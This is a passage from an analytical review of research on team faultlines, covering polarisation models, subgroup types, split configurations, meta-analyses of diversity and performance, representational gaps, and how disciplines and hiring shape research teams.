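Agents typically start out disliking only those who differ from them on all three attributes. If the attributes are unrelated, each agent has two or three such opposites among the other 19. If the attributes coincide perfectly, each agent has ten opposites, and the other nine match it on all three. The second team therefore starts with far more hostility, even though both teams are equally diverse.

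This hostility can turn a small chance difference into a large one. Suppose the attributes coincide perfectly, and on one question the opinions of one demographic group happen to average 0.05 while the other group's average −0.05. A member of the first group is pulled towards nine colleagues and pushed away from ten others. With the typical weights in the table, these forces balance when the member's opinion is about 0.12, well past the group's average. As members move past the average, the average rises, while the other group's average falls. The growing gap in opinions makes the two groups dislike each other more, which strengthens the push.

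In a typical run with a weak faultline, where the correlation between demographic attributes was 0.2, the team soon agreed on everything. In a typical run with a correlation of 0.8, the team split after about 60 rounds into two camps with opposite opinions, and the camps matched the demographic division almost perfectly. Flache and Mäs ran the model 500 times at each of six levels of faultline strength. Nearly every run ended in either complete agreement or complete polarisation, and polarisation became more common as the faultline got stronger. So a team can split along demographic lines even if its members' opinions don't correlate with their demographics at the start, at least if people behave as the model assumes.

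The most doubtful assumption is probably rejection, which Lau and Murnighan didn't make. It requires people to move away from an opinion because somebody they dislike holds it. An experimenter might ignore a theorist she dislikes, but that wouldn't change her own opinion. Models can also produce polarisation without rejection if agents exchange arguments and tend to choose partners who resemble them. In that case, polarisation is more likely when opinions and demographics are correlated at the start, so Lau and Murnighan's assumption of such a correlation may matter after all.

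The result also depends on how much demographics count relative to opinions. With three opinions instead of four, demographic opposites could never like each other, even if they agreed about everything. Flache and Mäs chose four because it was the smallest number for which polarisation wasn't trivial. With ten opinions, typical opposites would start out liking each other slightly, with a weight of about 0.03. I think the model therefore describes a team whose members have few opinions to agree or disagree about. That might be true in the first weeks of a project, but colleagues who have worked together for two years usually have opinions about many more than four things.

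The outcome also depends on who talks to whom, and when. In *Extended Flache and Mas (2008) 1.0.0*, a later version of the model, agents update their opinions after each conversation with one other agent. This produces more polarisation than when they take everyone into account at once. Polarisation is lower when agents are more likely to interact with those nearby. The stacked team differs because location coincides with discipline there, and nearby colleagues can moderate someone's opinions only if some of them disagree with that person.

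Later modelling also suggests that even a team with a strong faultline can overcome polarisation in the long run if some members share attributes with both sides. A theorist who moved to Boston would share a discipline with the Londoners and a city with the experimenters, and could keep some influence on both groups. This can't happen if nobody has attributes in common with both sides, as in the original stacked team.

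### Identity, resources and knowledge

Flache and Mäs treat all demographic differences alike, but people can divide for different reasons. Carton and Cummings (2012) developed a typology of subgroups to account for this in *A Theory of Subgroups in Work Teams*. Guo (2022) summarises its three types in *Examining an Important Assumption in the Faultline Literature*. Attributes such as age and gender tend to produce identity-based subgroups, pay and job level tend to produce resource-based ones, and educational and functional background tend to produce knowledge-based ones.

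*A Faultline-Based Model of Team Leadership* (Carton and Cummings, 2009), an earlier version of the theory, explains how each type would divide a team. It calls identity-based subgroups "cliques", which disagree about who people are and what they believe. Members of a clique are close to each other and lose touch with everyone else. If the stacked team divided this way, people in London might stop inviting people in Boston to informal discussions because Boston "isn't really interested in ideas". Telling everyone to think of themselves as one team might not help much, since people rarely want to give up an identity they value.

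Resource-based subgroups, or "coalitions", compete for limited resources, and one side tends to dominate the other. For example, if only the Boston office can approve computing time, the theorists might resent having to ask for permission, even if they like their Boston colleagues and understand their work well.

Knowledge-based subgroups, or "cohorts", have trouble working together because they think about the work differently. A theorist who says a method works may mean that it works in every case covered by a proof, while an experimenter may mean that it worked in the 40 cases she tried. Even if neither dislikes or outranks the other, they could agree to use the method and discover a month later that they had agreed to different things.

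A division by discipline isn't necessarily based on knowledge. It could start that way and become another kind of division, for instance if the experimenters' skills make them better paid, or if people become proud to be theorists. The problem would be different in each case, even though the staff list would look the same.

Carton and Cummings also argue that each of the three types is strongest under a different distribution of members. Cliques are strongest when a team has two groups at opposite ends of a scale. Coalitions are strongest when a small group has most of the resources and a large group has few. If a single person has everything, the division weakens again, because one person isn't a subgroup. Cohorts are strongest when members are spread evenly over as many subgroups as possible, with at least two people in each. For a team of six, this means three pairs, each with its own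 expertise. These propositions are derived from theory, and the 2009 paper doesn't test them.

The typology describes relations between subgroups but not within them. Guo points out that faultline researchers have mostly assumed that members of the same subgroup get along well. One reason to doubt this is that people tend to compare themselves with those who are similar to them. Guo predicted that members of a knowledge-based subgroup would have more conflict if they had similar levels of influence as experts. She tested this and related predictions by repeatedly surveying full-time employees in several work teams about each of their teammates. The results largely supported her predictions about knowledge-based subgroups, but mostly didn't support those about the other two types.

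If she is right, the theorists in London may not become closer when the team divides. They share a field, an office and a view of the next project, but they could also be competing to be the person everyone asks about theory. If they didn't become closer, that would count against accounts of activation in which ties within subgroups always strengthen as ties between subgroups weaken.

### Two equal halves, or a majority and a minority

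Researchers seem to disagree about whether a team is better off split evenly or unevenly. Polzer and colleagues found the strongest faultlines in student teams divided by location into two equal groups. In *Friends and Enemies Within*, a working paper later published as *Go (Con)figure*, O'Leary and Mortensen (2008) concluded that an uneven split is worse.

Uneven splits are common. O'Leary and Mortensen cite data from two large companies. In one, 68 of 115 geographically dispersed teams had a very uneven distribution of members across sites, and in the other, 193 of 214 had an uneven one. A typical example would be a large group at headquarters and one or two people in each regional office.

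O'Leary and Mortensen put undergraduates from a university in the United States and another in Canada into 62 teams of six. Nineteen teams had all six members at one university, 15 had five at one and one at the other, 11 were split four and two, and 17 were split three and three. Each team had about three weeks to write a report on a topic such as innovation or conflict management, including interviews with employees of real organisations. The two universities were in the same time zone, and the researchers tried to avoid teams in which location coincided with gender, nationality, language or other attributes. It did in seven teams, but removing them didn't change the pattern of results.

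Teams with at least two people at each site did worse than teams that were all in one place or had a single distant member. Their members felt less close to the team (an average of 3.03 against 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 6) and had more conflict (2.21 against 1.76 on a scale from 1 to 5). They also had more trouble coordinating their work and a poorer grasp of who knew what. Location alone was therefore enough to cause some trouble, without the overlap with nationality that made faultlines stronger in Polzer and colleagues' study.

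A single distant member caused no such trouble. Teams split five and one had the lowest conflict, at 1.69, and felt about as close (3.71) as teams in one place (3.78). The five rated the sixth member's contribution and influence about as highly as each other's, which suggests they weren't ignoring that person. O'Leary and Mortensen attribute this to the isolated member having no local subgroup to identify with, and so identifying with the whole team. Fau gives a team with one isolated member its maximum score, which would have been misleading here.

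Most of the evidence against uneven splits comes from the people in the minority. Pairs who worked with four people elsewhere rated their closeness to the team at 2.32, while subgroups of three or four averaged 3.15. The pairs also had a poorer grasp of who knew what. One student in a pair complained that the four people at the other site had "threatened to 'out-vote' us on several key decisions". The pairs reported more conflict and coordination problems too, but these differences could have been due to chance.

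For the team as a whole, the difference between even and uneven splits almost disappears. Teams split four and two averaged 2.96 for closeness and 2.23 for conflict. O'Leary and Mortensen's other averages imply that teams split three and three scored about 3.1 and 2.2, and the two researchers found no significant difference at this level. The closeness scores also imply that the four people in the majority averaged about 3.3, slightly more than people in evenly split teams. An uneven split seems to have left the team average much the same but concentrated the unhappiness in the two-person minority.

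The contradiction with Polzer and colleagues is also weaker than it looks, because none of their teams were split into a majority and a minority. As O'Leary and Mortensen describe the study, some teams had three people at each of two sites, some had two at each of three, and some had one at each of six. The teams with two sites had the most conflict and the least trust, and the teams with six sites did best. This is good evidence that two groups of three are worse than three groups of two, but it doesn't show whether they are worse than a group of four and a group of two. O'Leary and Mortensen compared three-three and four-two splits in only 28 teams and found little difference overall.

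Both studies used students on temporary projects, and O'Leary and Mortensen didn't grade the teams' reports, because they expected some configurations to do worse. A minority in a real organisation may have more to lose from being outvoted, but it may also have more time to find allies.

In *The impact of subgroup type and subgroup configurational properties* (2013), Carton and Cummings predicted that the effects of the number and balance of subgroups would depend on whether the subgroups form around identity or knowledge. Two equally sized groups with rival identities can reach a standoff, which a third group might prevent. Equally sized groups with different expertise may be useful, because no speciality is outnumbered. This distinction could explain some apparent contradictions, since a result from teams divided by nationality wouldn't have to hold for teams divided by training.

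But the distinction does less to reconcile the two student studies, because both divided people by location. Polzer and colleagues' subgroups were arguably more about identity, since people at a site sometimes shared a nationality. The pairs in O'Leary and Mortensen's study were arguably mainly short of votes, but votes are a resource, and the 2013 prediction is about identity and knowledge. O'Leary and Mortensen explain their results by social categorisation, which would make their subgroups identity-based as well. The theory would then imply that the evenly split teams should do worst, but they did about as well as the uneven ones.

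## What faultlines do to a team's work

The best-known estimate of how much harm faultlines do is a correlation of −0.14 with team performance, and it comes from a retracted paper. *Demographic Faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2011) combined 311 data points from earlier research. Its result looked like strong support for Lau and Murnighan because differences in age (−0.07), sex (−0.05) and race (−0.03) had much weaker correlations with performance, which suggested that how differences lined up mattered more than how much difference there was.

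According to Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing*, Thatcher and Patel then discovered errors that they thought might affect their conclusions. Patel told the site, which reports on withdrawn research, that they planned to retract the paper, redo the calculations and resubmit it. In 2023, Zhang and Chen still cited a 2012 review by the same two researchers as evidence that faultlines are generally bad for teams.

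### More conflict, but not clearly worse work

Thatcher and Patel returned to the question in 2024 with two colleagues. They found more conflict in teams with stronger dormant faultlines, but no direct relation between dormant faultlines and either performance or satisfaction.

This combination is a little surprising, because teams with more conflict tend to perform worse. *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, a meta-analysis, found this pattern for conflict about the task, personal relationships, how teams organise the work, and status. But the results for task and relationship conflict varied a lot between settings, so more conflict needn't harm every team.

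Faultlines may also have a benefit that partly offsets the damage. When Thatcher and colleagues adjusted for activation, teams with stronger dormant faultlines had more information elaboration, meaning members exchanged, discussed and combined more of what they knew. Teams with stronger activated faultlines had less of it.

An example with invented numbers shows how both could be true. Suppose that raising faultline strength by one point makes members perceive 0.2 points more division, and that each point of perceived division lowers information elaboration by 0.4 points. Through this route, elaboration falls by 0.08 points. If the stronger faultline also raises elaboration by 0.08 points in some other way, the two effects cancel and there is no overall correlation. A researcher can still find the benefit by comparing teams with the same level of perceived division.

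It is less clear how a faultline might help a team's work. In the stacked team, an experimenter with a half-formed objection to a proof can try it out on the other experimenter, who sits nearby and understands it. She can then take a better objection to the theorists, with someone to back her up. In the crossed team she would have to raise it alone. The stacked team would benefit only if the people in Boston still wanted to tell the people in London what they thought.

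*Social Category Salience Moderates the Effect of Diversity Faultlines on Information Elaboration* argues that a faultline in a team's composition may not reflect how far its members sort each other into categories, though researchers have often treated it as a measure of this.

The positive result may, however, be a statistical artifact of comparing teams with the same level of activation. Suppose a stacked team and a crossed team report equally little division. The stacked team had more reason to divide, so something probably prevented it, such as a leader who makes the two offices talk to each other every day. That leader would also increase information elaboration, and the comparison would wrongly attribute that increase to the faultline. Thatcher and colleagues' finding therefore isn't a reason to build stronger faultlines into a team, even if you expect to keep them dormant.

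Dormant faultlines generally had no direct relation with performance, but they were associated with worse performance in laboratory studies and in teams other than top management teams and company boards.

The exception for ordinary teams is important here because a research group isn't a board. The exception may be due to how researchers measure performance. Zhang and Chen point out that studies of top management teams measure the performance of the whole firm. A company's profits depend on its competitors, customers and the wider economy, so even a badly divided set of executives might have little visible effect on them. The effect of a division is easier to see in a report that four people wrote together.

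The laboratory result is harder to apply to a working group because teams in experiments are usually new and temporary, and their members may know little about each other beyond what they can see. But experimenters can control who joins which team, which makes it easier to rule out other causes. Laboratory teams are also not top management teams, so the two exceptions may partly reflect the same studies.

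### Different training and different views of the task

Zhang and Chen thought that results had been inconsistent partly because researchers treated very different faultlines as one thing. Like Bezrukova and colleagues, they expected social faultlines to do harm, but they expected only surface-level task faultlines to be useful.

To check this, they took the 32 articles in their pool that had suitable data and dealt with a clearly social or clearly task-related faultline. They divided interactions between team members into two groups. *Social interaction* includes trust, cohesion and the absence of personal conflict. *Task interaction* includes sharing information, learning from each other and the absence of conflict about the work. A positive correlation means that teams with stronger faultlines had better interaction.

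| Attributes that form the faultline | Social interaction | Task interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-level social, such as age and gender | −0.072 | −0.085 |
| Surface-level task, such as education and function | 0.087 | 0.173 |
| Deep-level social, such as personality and values | −0.134 | −0.247 |
| Deep-level task, such as commitment to the goal | −0.254 | −0.280 |

All of these values except 0.087 differ significantly from zero. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.071 to 0.276 for 0.173 and −0.402 to −0.157 for −0.280. They don't overlap, so the difference between the two kinds of task faultline is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

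Zhang and Chen explain the result by saying that people readily accept differences in skill. An experimenter doesn't expect a theorist to know how to run a training job, and she may be glad to have someone who can tell her whether an argument is valid. It's harder to accept that half the team thinks the project is pointless, and more conversation might only make it clearer how little the two halves agree. Zhang and Chen's examples of deep-level task attributes don't include beliefs about how AI could cause harm, so the result may not extend to threat models.

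The positive correlation for training and function doesn't show that it's good for these attributes to coincide. A team with a strong faultline in education and function must also be diverse in both, and Zhang and Chen pooled simple correlations, which don't separate the effect of having different kinds of expertise from the effect of how they line up. The stacked and crossed teams contain the same expertise, and a correlation of 0.173 doesn't show which of them would share more information. It might just mean that both would do better than a team of four theorists.

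It also concerns faultlines made up entirely of task attributes. Zhang and Chen left out 47 articles at this stage because they couldn't clearly classify the faultlines as social or task-related. Real divisions often mix the two. If a group's theorists are mostly men in their forties and its experimenters mostly women in their twenties, their colleagues can't respond to the difference in training separately from the differences in age and gender. The same is true of the stacked team, where training coincides with location.

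The outcome measures are also broad. Task interaction combines conflict about the work, scored as bad, and information sharing, scored as good, on one scale. A theorist who tells an experimenter that her results don't support her conclusion is arguably doing both. A team that argues constantly and shares everything could get the same score as one that rarely argues and shares little, though for a research team that difference would be large.

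The negative correlations for deep-level faultlines don't show whether the faultline came first. Poor interaction doesn't change anyone's doctorate, but it may change how they feel about the work. If the two people in Boston feel that nobody listens to them, they may become less committed to the team's goal and find the work less meaningful. They will then share two deep-level task attributes that distinguish them from the people in London. A researcher who surveys the team at that point will find a strong faultline and poor interaction, but the poor interaction will have caused the faultline.

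Some people do join a team with different ideas about what it's for, and those initial differences likely cause trouble sometimes. But the correlation of −0.280 probably overstates how much trouble they cause.

### Which faultlines people notice

In Zhang and Chen's full pool, deep-level faultlines also correlated more strongly with subgroups (0.489) than surface-level ones did (0.134). They argue that people rely more on values and attitudes than on age or job title when choosing whom to work with, because values and attitudes reveal more about a colleague.

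The 0.489 estimate comes from only three studies, so one more large study could change it considerably. Its confidence interval runs from 0.151 to 0.827. The lower end is about the same as the estimate for surface-level faultlines, while the upper end would mean that you could predict a team's subgroups fairly well from its members' attitudes. Zhang and Chen report that the difference between the two types is highly significant, but they advise caution about the 0.489 estimate.

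In Thatcher and colleagues' pooled data, dormant faultlines were more closely related to activated ones when they were based on demographic attributes, which seems to point in the opposite direction. The two classifications may not match exactly, because Zhang and Chen's surface-level category includes education and job function as well as age and gender. Still, most demographic attributes are surface-level, so you would expect the results to agree if deep-level faultlines were much easier to activate.

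Both could be partly right. People may quickly notice that a team divides by age or nationality but take longer to discover a division in values, which then matters more to them. The present evidence doesn't establish whether hidden disagreements or visible differences are the main danger.

### How a faultline could affect performance

Zhang and Chen proposed that members divide into subgroups along a faultline, that the subgroups make the team's interaction worse, and that the poor interaction lowers its performance. To estimate the effect of this whole chain, they fitted its three links together in one statistical model and multiplied the strengths of the links.

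You can get close to their answer using the simple correlations. For deep-level faultlines, the correlation with subgroups is 0.489. The correlation between subgroups and interaction quality, which here combines social and task interaction, is −0.321. Multiplying these gives −0.157, an estimate of how much a deep-level faultline worsens interaction by way of subgroups. Interaction quality has a correlation of 0.334 with performance, so multiplying again gives −0.052 for the full chain:

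0.489 × (−0.321) × 0.334 = −0.052

Zhang and Chen's model gives an effect of −0.174 on interaction and −0.049 on performance. These figures differ slightly from the simple products because the model adjusts each link for the other variables. For surface-level faultlines, the same multiplication gives −0.014, and the model gives −0.015.

Both effects on performance are small. They are measured in standard deviations, so if student teams' marks out of 100 had a standard deviation of 10, a team whose surface-level faultline was one standard deviation stronger would lose 0.15 of a mark through this chain. The same increase in a deep-level faultline would lose it about half a mark, and the confidence interval for that estimate (−0.107 to −0.001 standard deviations) only just excludes zero.

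The weakest part of the calculation is probably the link between subgroups and interaction quality, because team members rated both. A member whose paper was just rejected may be more inclined to say that the team has split and that nobody communicates. If several members feel the same way, the two ratings will be correlated even if the supposed subgroups did not affect how members interacted.

The two measures also overlap in meaning. Zhang and Chen define subgroup formation as frequent interaction within subgroups and less interaction between them, then relate it to a measure of interaction that includes communication, cooperation and cohesion. A team whose halves rarely talk to each other will, almost by definition, score high on subgroup formation and low on interaction. Zhang and Chen recognise that the two are hard to separate, and suggest measuring trust, conflict and information exchange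 within and between subgroups instead of giving the whole team one score. That would show whether the two theorists in London trust each other more or trust their colleagues in Boston less.

Zhang and Chen used objective measures of performance when a study had them, and found no significant difference between results based on those measures and results based on ratings. But they only checked this for the correlation between dormant faultlines and performance, so we don't know how much members' moods inflated the correlation between subgroups and interaction.

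Most of the correlations Zhang and Chen pooled come from studies that measured everything at about the same time, so they can't show whether noticing subgroups worsened communication or poor communication made members notice subgroups.

Zhang and Chen go further and conclude that subgroups and interaction quality are necessary for surface-level and deep-level faultlines to damage performance, partly because the direct relations were not significant once the model included both steps. But the direct relation between deep-level faultlines and performance was 0.129, which is larger than the indirect effect and has the opposite sign, so the data don't show that it's zero.

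They also compared this model with a simpler one that leaves out the five direct paths. Their figures show that the two models fit about equally well, although they report that the simpler one fits significantly better. Leaving out the paths changed chi-squared, a measure of fit, by 4.173, and the change would have to exceed 11.07 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The similar fit is a reasonable argument for using the simpler model, but it doesn't rule out that faultlines also affect performance in some other way.

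The apparent benefit of differences in training and function doesn't seem to work through subgroups. The estimated effect through subgroups was 0.007 for task interaction, and its interval included zero. If the benefit is real, theorists and experimenters can learn from each other without anyone thinking of the team as two camps. This fits Thatcher and colleagues' finding that dormant faultlines were associated with more information elaboration after adjustment for activation.

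The separate results for deep-level social and task faultlines are too unstable to support firm conclusions. Fewer than three studies examined how either type relates to subgroups, so Zhang and Chen put the estimates in an appendix with a warning. The estimated effect of deep-level social faultlines on social interaction through subgroups alone is −0.295, for example, while the whole correlation is −0.134. Both figures could be right only if these faultlines also improved social interaction substantially in some other way. Differences between the few available studies seem more likely to explain the gap.

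### Whether time together helps

Zhang and Chen predicted that people would care less about surface-level faultlines as they got to know each other, but that deep-level ones would do more damage as people discovered what their colleagues really thought.

Their comparison of short-lived and longer-lived teams supported the prediction for surface-level faultlines and subgroups, where the difference was statistically significant. There were too few studies to make the same comparison for deep-level faultlines. The other results were mixed:

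| Faultline and outcome | Short-term teams | Long-term teams | Did the difference support the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-level, interaction quality | 0.005 | −0.078* | No, it went the other way |
| Surface-level, performance | −0.039 | −0.004 | No, it was not significant |
| Deep-level, interaction quality | −0.065* | −0.111 | No, it was not significant |
| Deep-level, performance | 0.076 | −0.130 | Yes, it was significant |

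An asterisk marks a correlation that differs significantly from zero.

The first row counts against the idea that people get over visible differences. In long-term teams, stronger surface-level faultlines went with slightly worse interaction, even though they were only weakly related to perceived subgroups. Perhaps people stop describing their team as divided but keep some of the habits they formed when it was. The correlation is so small, though, that it may not need much explanation.

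The last row is the best evidence that deep-level faultlines get worse with time, but neither of its correlations is distinguishable from zero by itself. Zhang and Chen found only that the two differ from each other, which is weaker than finding that deep-level faultlines harm performance in long-term teams.

Two of the five comparisons they could make supported their predictions. They expect the others to become significant once there are more studies to combine. That could happen, but a difference can also disappear with more data, and the one for surface-level faultlines and interaction would have to reverse direction before it could support their prediction.

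Comparing different teams can also understate the harm faultlines do, because teams that divide badly might break up within their first year and leave only the survivors to study. Zhang and Chen acknowledge that they can't tell whether the effects of faultlines grow or shrink over time.

### Diversity and performance

The retracted correlation had suggested that faultlines predict performance better than diversity does. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) assembled the largest set of evidence on how well diversity itself predicts performance. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, they combined 2,638 results from 615 reports published between 1961 and 2023. They searched in 13 languages, whereas almost all earlier meta-analyses had used only sources in English.

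Three types of diversity had positive average correlations with performance, all below 0.1: demographic (such as age and nationality), job-related (such as function and tenure), and cognitive (including personality and level of education). A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variation in performance.

With this much data, even a trivial correlation can be statistically significant. Wallrich and colleagues therefore used equivalence tests, which check whether a correlation is large enough to matter, not just whether it differs from zero. They concluded that these averages were statistically significant but too small to matter. Their main results also held up when they checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking findings.

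Lau and Murnighan's argument would explain why the averages are weak and why results vary between studies. But the averages would also be weak if diversity didn't matter much, and the results could vary because of differences in tasks, cultures or measurement. To support the faultline explanation, researchers would have to show that alignment predicts performance after adjusting for diversity. The simple correlations in Zhang and Chen's analysis don't include that adjustment.

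Diversity may also have helpful and harmful effects that offset each other. According to *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects*, research on diversity hasn't paid enough attention to how the social and informational processes behind these effects interact. Measuring only conflict will tend to make diversity look bad, while measuring only information exchange may make it look good.

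A meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues (2021), which Wallrich and colleagues summarise, is a partial check on Zhang and Chen's results for deep-level attributes. It found that diversity in personality, values and culture was correlated with more conflict (0.14) and worse team processes (−0.13), but barely with performance (−0.01). Although the study measured diversity rather than faultlines, it suggests that differences in values can make a team less pleasant to work in without making its work noticeably worse.

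Differences in training may also improve a team's performance only slightly, even when they bring a fairly clear improvement in how its members share information. Zhang and Chen found a correlation of 0.173 between faultlines based on training and task interaction, but they didn't test whether these faultlines improve performance. Multiplying 0.173 by the correlation of 0.334 between interaction quality and performance gives a rough estimate of 0.06. This is close to the 0.05 that van Dijk and colleagues found for job-related diversity and performance in 2012, in another meta-analysis that Wallrich and colleagues summarise.

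Wallrich and colleagues also expected the effects of diversity to depend on how long a team had been together and how closely its members relied on each other, but neither made a substantial difference. The result for time is another reason to doubt that a team can wait for its differences to stop mattering, though it also gives little reason to fear that their effects will steadily worsen.

The type of work mattered more. Correlations between diversity and performance were more positive for complex tasks and for tasks that needed creativity and innovation, and most research involves both. Even so, Wallrich and colleagues found few conditions in which the correlation was substantial.

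## How disciplines and hiring shape research teams

A label such as "theorist" can stand for several differences at once. Years of training give scientists a vocabulary, a sense of which problems are interesting and a standard for when a claim has enough support. Their discipline also tends to determine where they publish and who will judge their next job application. So two researchers from different fields may disagree about what a project needs even if they get on well and both want it to succeed.

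### Solving different problems under one name

A representational gap is a difference in how team members define the problem they are working on. The term comes from Cronin and Weingart (2007), who argue in *Representational gaps, information processing, and conflict in functionally diverse teams* that people with different functions in a team are more likely to see its task differently, and so to disagree about what would count as success. They expect this to cause conflict, because each person's solution can look like a failure to someone who is solving a different problem.

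Suppose the stacked team needs a fast method for comparing the items in its datasets. A theorist calls a method fast if the number of steps grows slowly as the dataset gets bigger, while an experimenter calls it fast if it finishes quickly on the data she has. Of two available methods, the first takes n² steps for n items and the second takes 1,000n. The experimenter's datasets have 500 items, so the first method takes 250,000 steps and the second takes 500,000. With 10,000 items, the first would take 100 million steps and the second only 10 million. The theorist recommends the second method and the experimenter recommends the first, and each is right given what they took "fast" to mean.

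A theorist and an experimenter on the same team may disagree about which of two methods is faster because they mean different things by "fast". The theorist can prove that his method is faster for every dataset with more than 1,000 items, and the experimenter can time both methods on all the data the team has collected. More evidence won't settle the disagreement, since neither doubts the other's facts. Until they notice that they are using the word differently, he may think she is being short-sighted, and she may think he is showing off.

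Such confusion can last for weeks. *Mind the mind*, an article on research into how people and ecosystems affect each other, describes a project on the mental barriers to action on climate change. Its members spent several weeks trying to agree on a framework for their analysis. They misunderstood each other, mainly because they hadn't explained their different views of the concepts involved. The article is more broadly about the word "cognition", which researchers often wrongly assume everyone understands as they do. *Conflict across representational gaps* (Cronin and Weingart, 2019) likewise connects gaps in scientific communication to the assumptions people make when addressing someone with different knowledge.

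A faultline needs more than one person on each side, and those on the same side have to define the problem in much the same way. This is likely in the stacked team, where each pair trained in the same field and works in the same office. But if one of the theorists used to run experiments, she might also want the method that finishes first on 500 items. Discipline is only a rough guide to how someone sees a problem, so an index of faultline strength based on discipline will miss such exceptions.

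*Beyond Diversity and Homogeneity* (2024) treats different ways of thinking as a representational gap only when they are incompatible. If one person looks for the case in which a method would fail while another checks how it usually behaves, there is no gap, because the team can use both answers. In two laboratory studies, representational gaps were associated with more personal conflict and worse performance. Wudaru and Prencipe (2026) use the term more broadly, to include different views of a team's routines and goals, and consider the gaps a persistent obstacle to coordination.

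Some conflict over how to define a problem may be useful early on, before a team has committed to a solution. *Conflict May Enhance Team Performance*, in strategy+business, summarises a 2008 working paper in which Weingart, Gergana Todorova and Cronin surveyed 21 teams of design, engineering and business students and concluded that conflict could improve creativity and performance. Twenty-one student teams are weak evidence against the laboratory results, and the two findings may concern different stages of the work. For example, an argument about what "fast" means causes less rework before anyone has written code than it does a month later.

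### Trading results without sharing a worldview

The theorist and the experimenter don't have to agree on what "fast" means. He could tell her that his method is better above 1,000 items and hers is better below, and she could then choose which to use. The historian of science Peter Galison thought much of twentieth-century physics had worked this way.

In *Image and Logic* (1997), Galison described theorists, experimenters and instrument builders in physics as separate subcultures. Each had its own skills, standards of argument and history, so a revolution in theory didn't necessarily coincide with a change in instruments. They coordinated in what he called trading zones. He took the idea from anthropologists, who had described how people from different societies can agree on how to exchange goods while disagreeing about what the goods mean.

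One of his examples is early research on fast-moving electrons. Theorists disagreed deeply about what an electron was and why its mass should appear to increase with speed. Experimenters could work with them without settling the disagreement. They needed each theory's prediction of how far electrons would bend in electric and magnetic fields, the theorists needed measurements of the bending, and both sides understood these numbers well enough to exchange them.

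Galison also thought that regular exchange produced simplified shared languages, much as trade between peoples can produce a pidgin. During the Second World War, physicists and engineers worked together on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The theorist Julian Schwinger learned to express his results about electromagnetic fields as equivalent electrical circuits, which engineers could use without working through the field theory behind them.

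This account suggests that a research team can leave some representational gaps open, as long as its members know what to exchange. Weingart set a somewhat higher standard at a meeting on science communication. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Science of Science Communication III* (2018), she said that colleagues need to understand how each other approaches a problem, including their priorities and constraints, but needn't acquire each other's knowledge. The theorist in the example has to know at least that the size of the dataset matters to his colleague, or he wouldn't think to tell her where the two methods cross.

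Galison's cases are historical, and several are collaborations that became famous because they produced results. They show that trade between subcultures is possible, but they don't show how often it fails. Trade is also easier when each side can use what it receives while continuing with its own work. The stacked team's two offices can't do that when the team has the resources for only a proof or an experiment next quarter. They have to make one decision together, and their different definitions of the problem will lead them to different choices.

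### Larger and more mixed research groups

Most of the evidence on faultlines comes from companies, laboratory experiments and student teams. The most direct evidence on research groups comes from Jonathon Cummings, Sara Kiesler and their colleagues, who studied how output varied with the number of people, disciplines and institutions involved.

Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues (2013), in *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, expected mixed groups to have more trouble as they got larger. They reasoned that differences weaken people's identification with a group, and that larger groups depend more on this identification because their members are harder to motivate and coordinate. They compared the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects started and five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more in total, but the gain from additional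 members was smaller in groups with more disciplines or more institutions.

Harvard Business Review's *Smaller, More-Homogeneous Research Groups Are More Productive per Researcher* (2013) reports that, among groups with several disciplines, published output per researcher was 42% lower on average in groups of 13 than in groups of five. At that rate, the larger group has 160% more people but produces only about 50% more output (13 × 0.58 ÷ 5 ≈ 1.5).

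In interviews, members of large, mixed groups complained that they didn't know their colleagues well, lacked personal chemistry and had trouble communicating, which fits the researchers' explanation. But nobody assigned the groups their sizes or disciplines, and large groups with many disciplines may take on harder problems or spend years building an instrument that leads to few papers of their own but is very useful to others. Measuring earlier productivity helps adjust for how prolific the members already were, but not for what the new project required.

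The study also measured heterogeneity, not faultline strength, so it can't distinguish a group in which members of the same discipline also share a university from one in which each discipline is spread across universities. The 2013 results are good evidence that growth brings smaller returns in a mixed group, but they don't show whether aligning the group's differences reduces those returns further.

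### Disciplines and universities

Earlier research by Cummings and Kiesler suggests that working across universities causes more trouble than working across disciplines. Their 2005 study, whose abstract appears in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, covered 62 collaborations supported by the US National Science Foundation. Projects led by researchers from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those with fewer, but projects involving more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced this disadvantage only slightly.

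Universities differ in ways that have little to do with science. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) mentions differences in teaching calendars, technologies, and interpretations of the rules on human subjects and intellectual property. If two universities' terms start at different times, collaborators may struggle to schedule their research even when they agree completely about it.

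In a larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) tried to explain the disadvantage by examining 491 projects funded by the same foundation. The outcomes included new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects did better when researchers coordinated more, especially by dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge to each other. But researchers coordinated less on projects with more universities, and this statistically accounted for those projects' poorer outcomes.

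The 2007 analysis makes it plausible that projects suffer because distant researchers neglect coordination, but it does not rule out the reverse. If an experiment fails early, the people at the other university may see little point in another meeting, and the project will then have both poor results and poor coordination.

The number of disciplines did no harm in the 2005 study but reduced the returns from growth in the 2013 study. The earlier study had only 62 projects, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also relied on projects' self-reports, while the later one used publications and citations. Both results could still be right if small groups manage their disciplinary differences fairly well, because the later finding is about large groups that combine many disciplines.

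Having worked together before seems to help with both kinds of boundary. In a third study, from 2008, Cummings and Kiesler analysed 3,911 pairs of collaborators. Pairs with an earlier joint project had stronger working ties, and distance and disciplinary differences weakened those ties less. Some of this is probably selection, since people who disliked their first project together are less likely to start another. The finding is still a reason for a growing team to consider hiring people its members have worked with. The risk is that one founder hires several people from her old laboratory, who share a history that the rest of the team lacks.

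### How four hires can change a team

Hiring can create a faultline where none existed. Suppose the crossed team from the start of the report, with one theorist and one experimenter in each office, consists of four founders who all started on the same day. Its Fau is 0.50, the lowest possible score for a team with two evenly divided attributes. Hiring date doesn't affect the score yet because it is the same for everyone.

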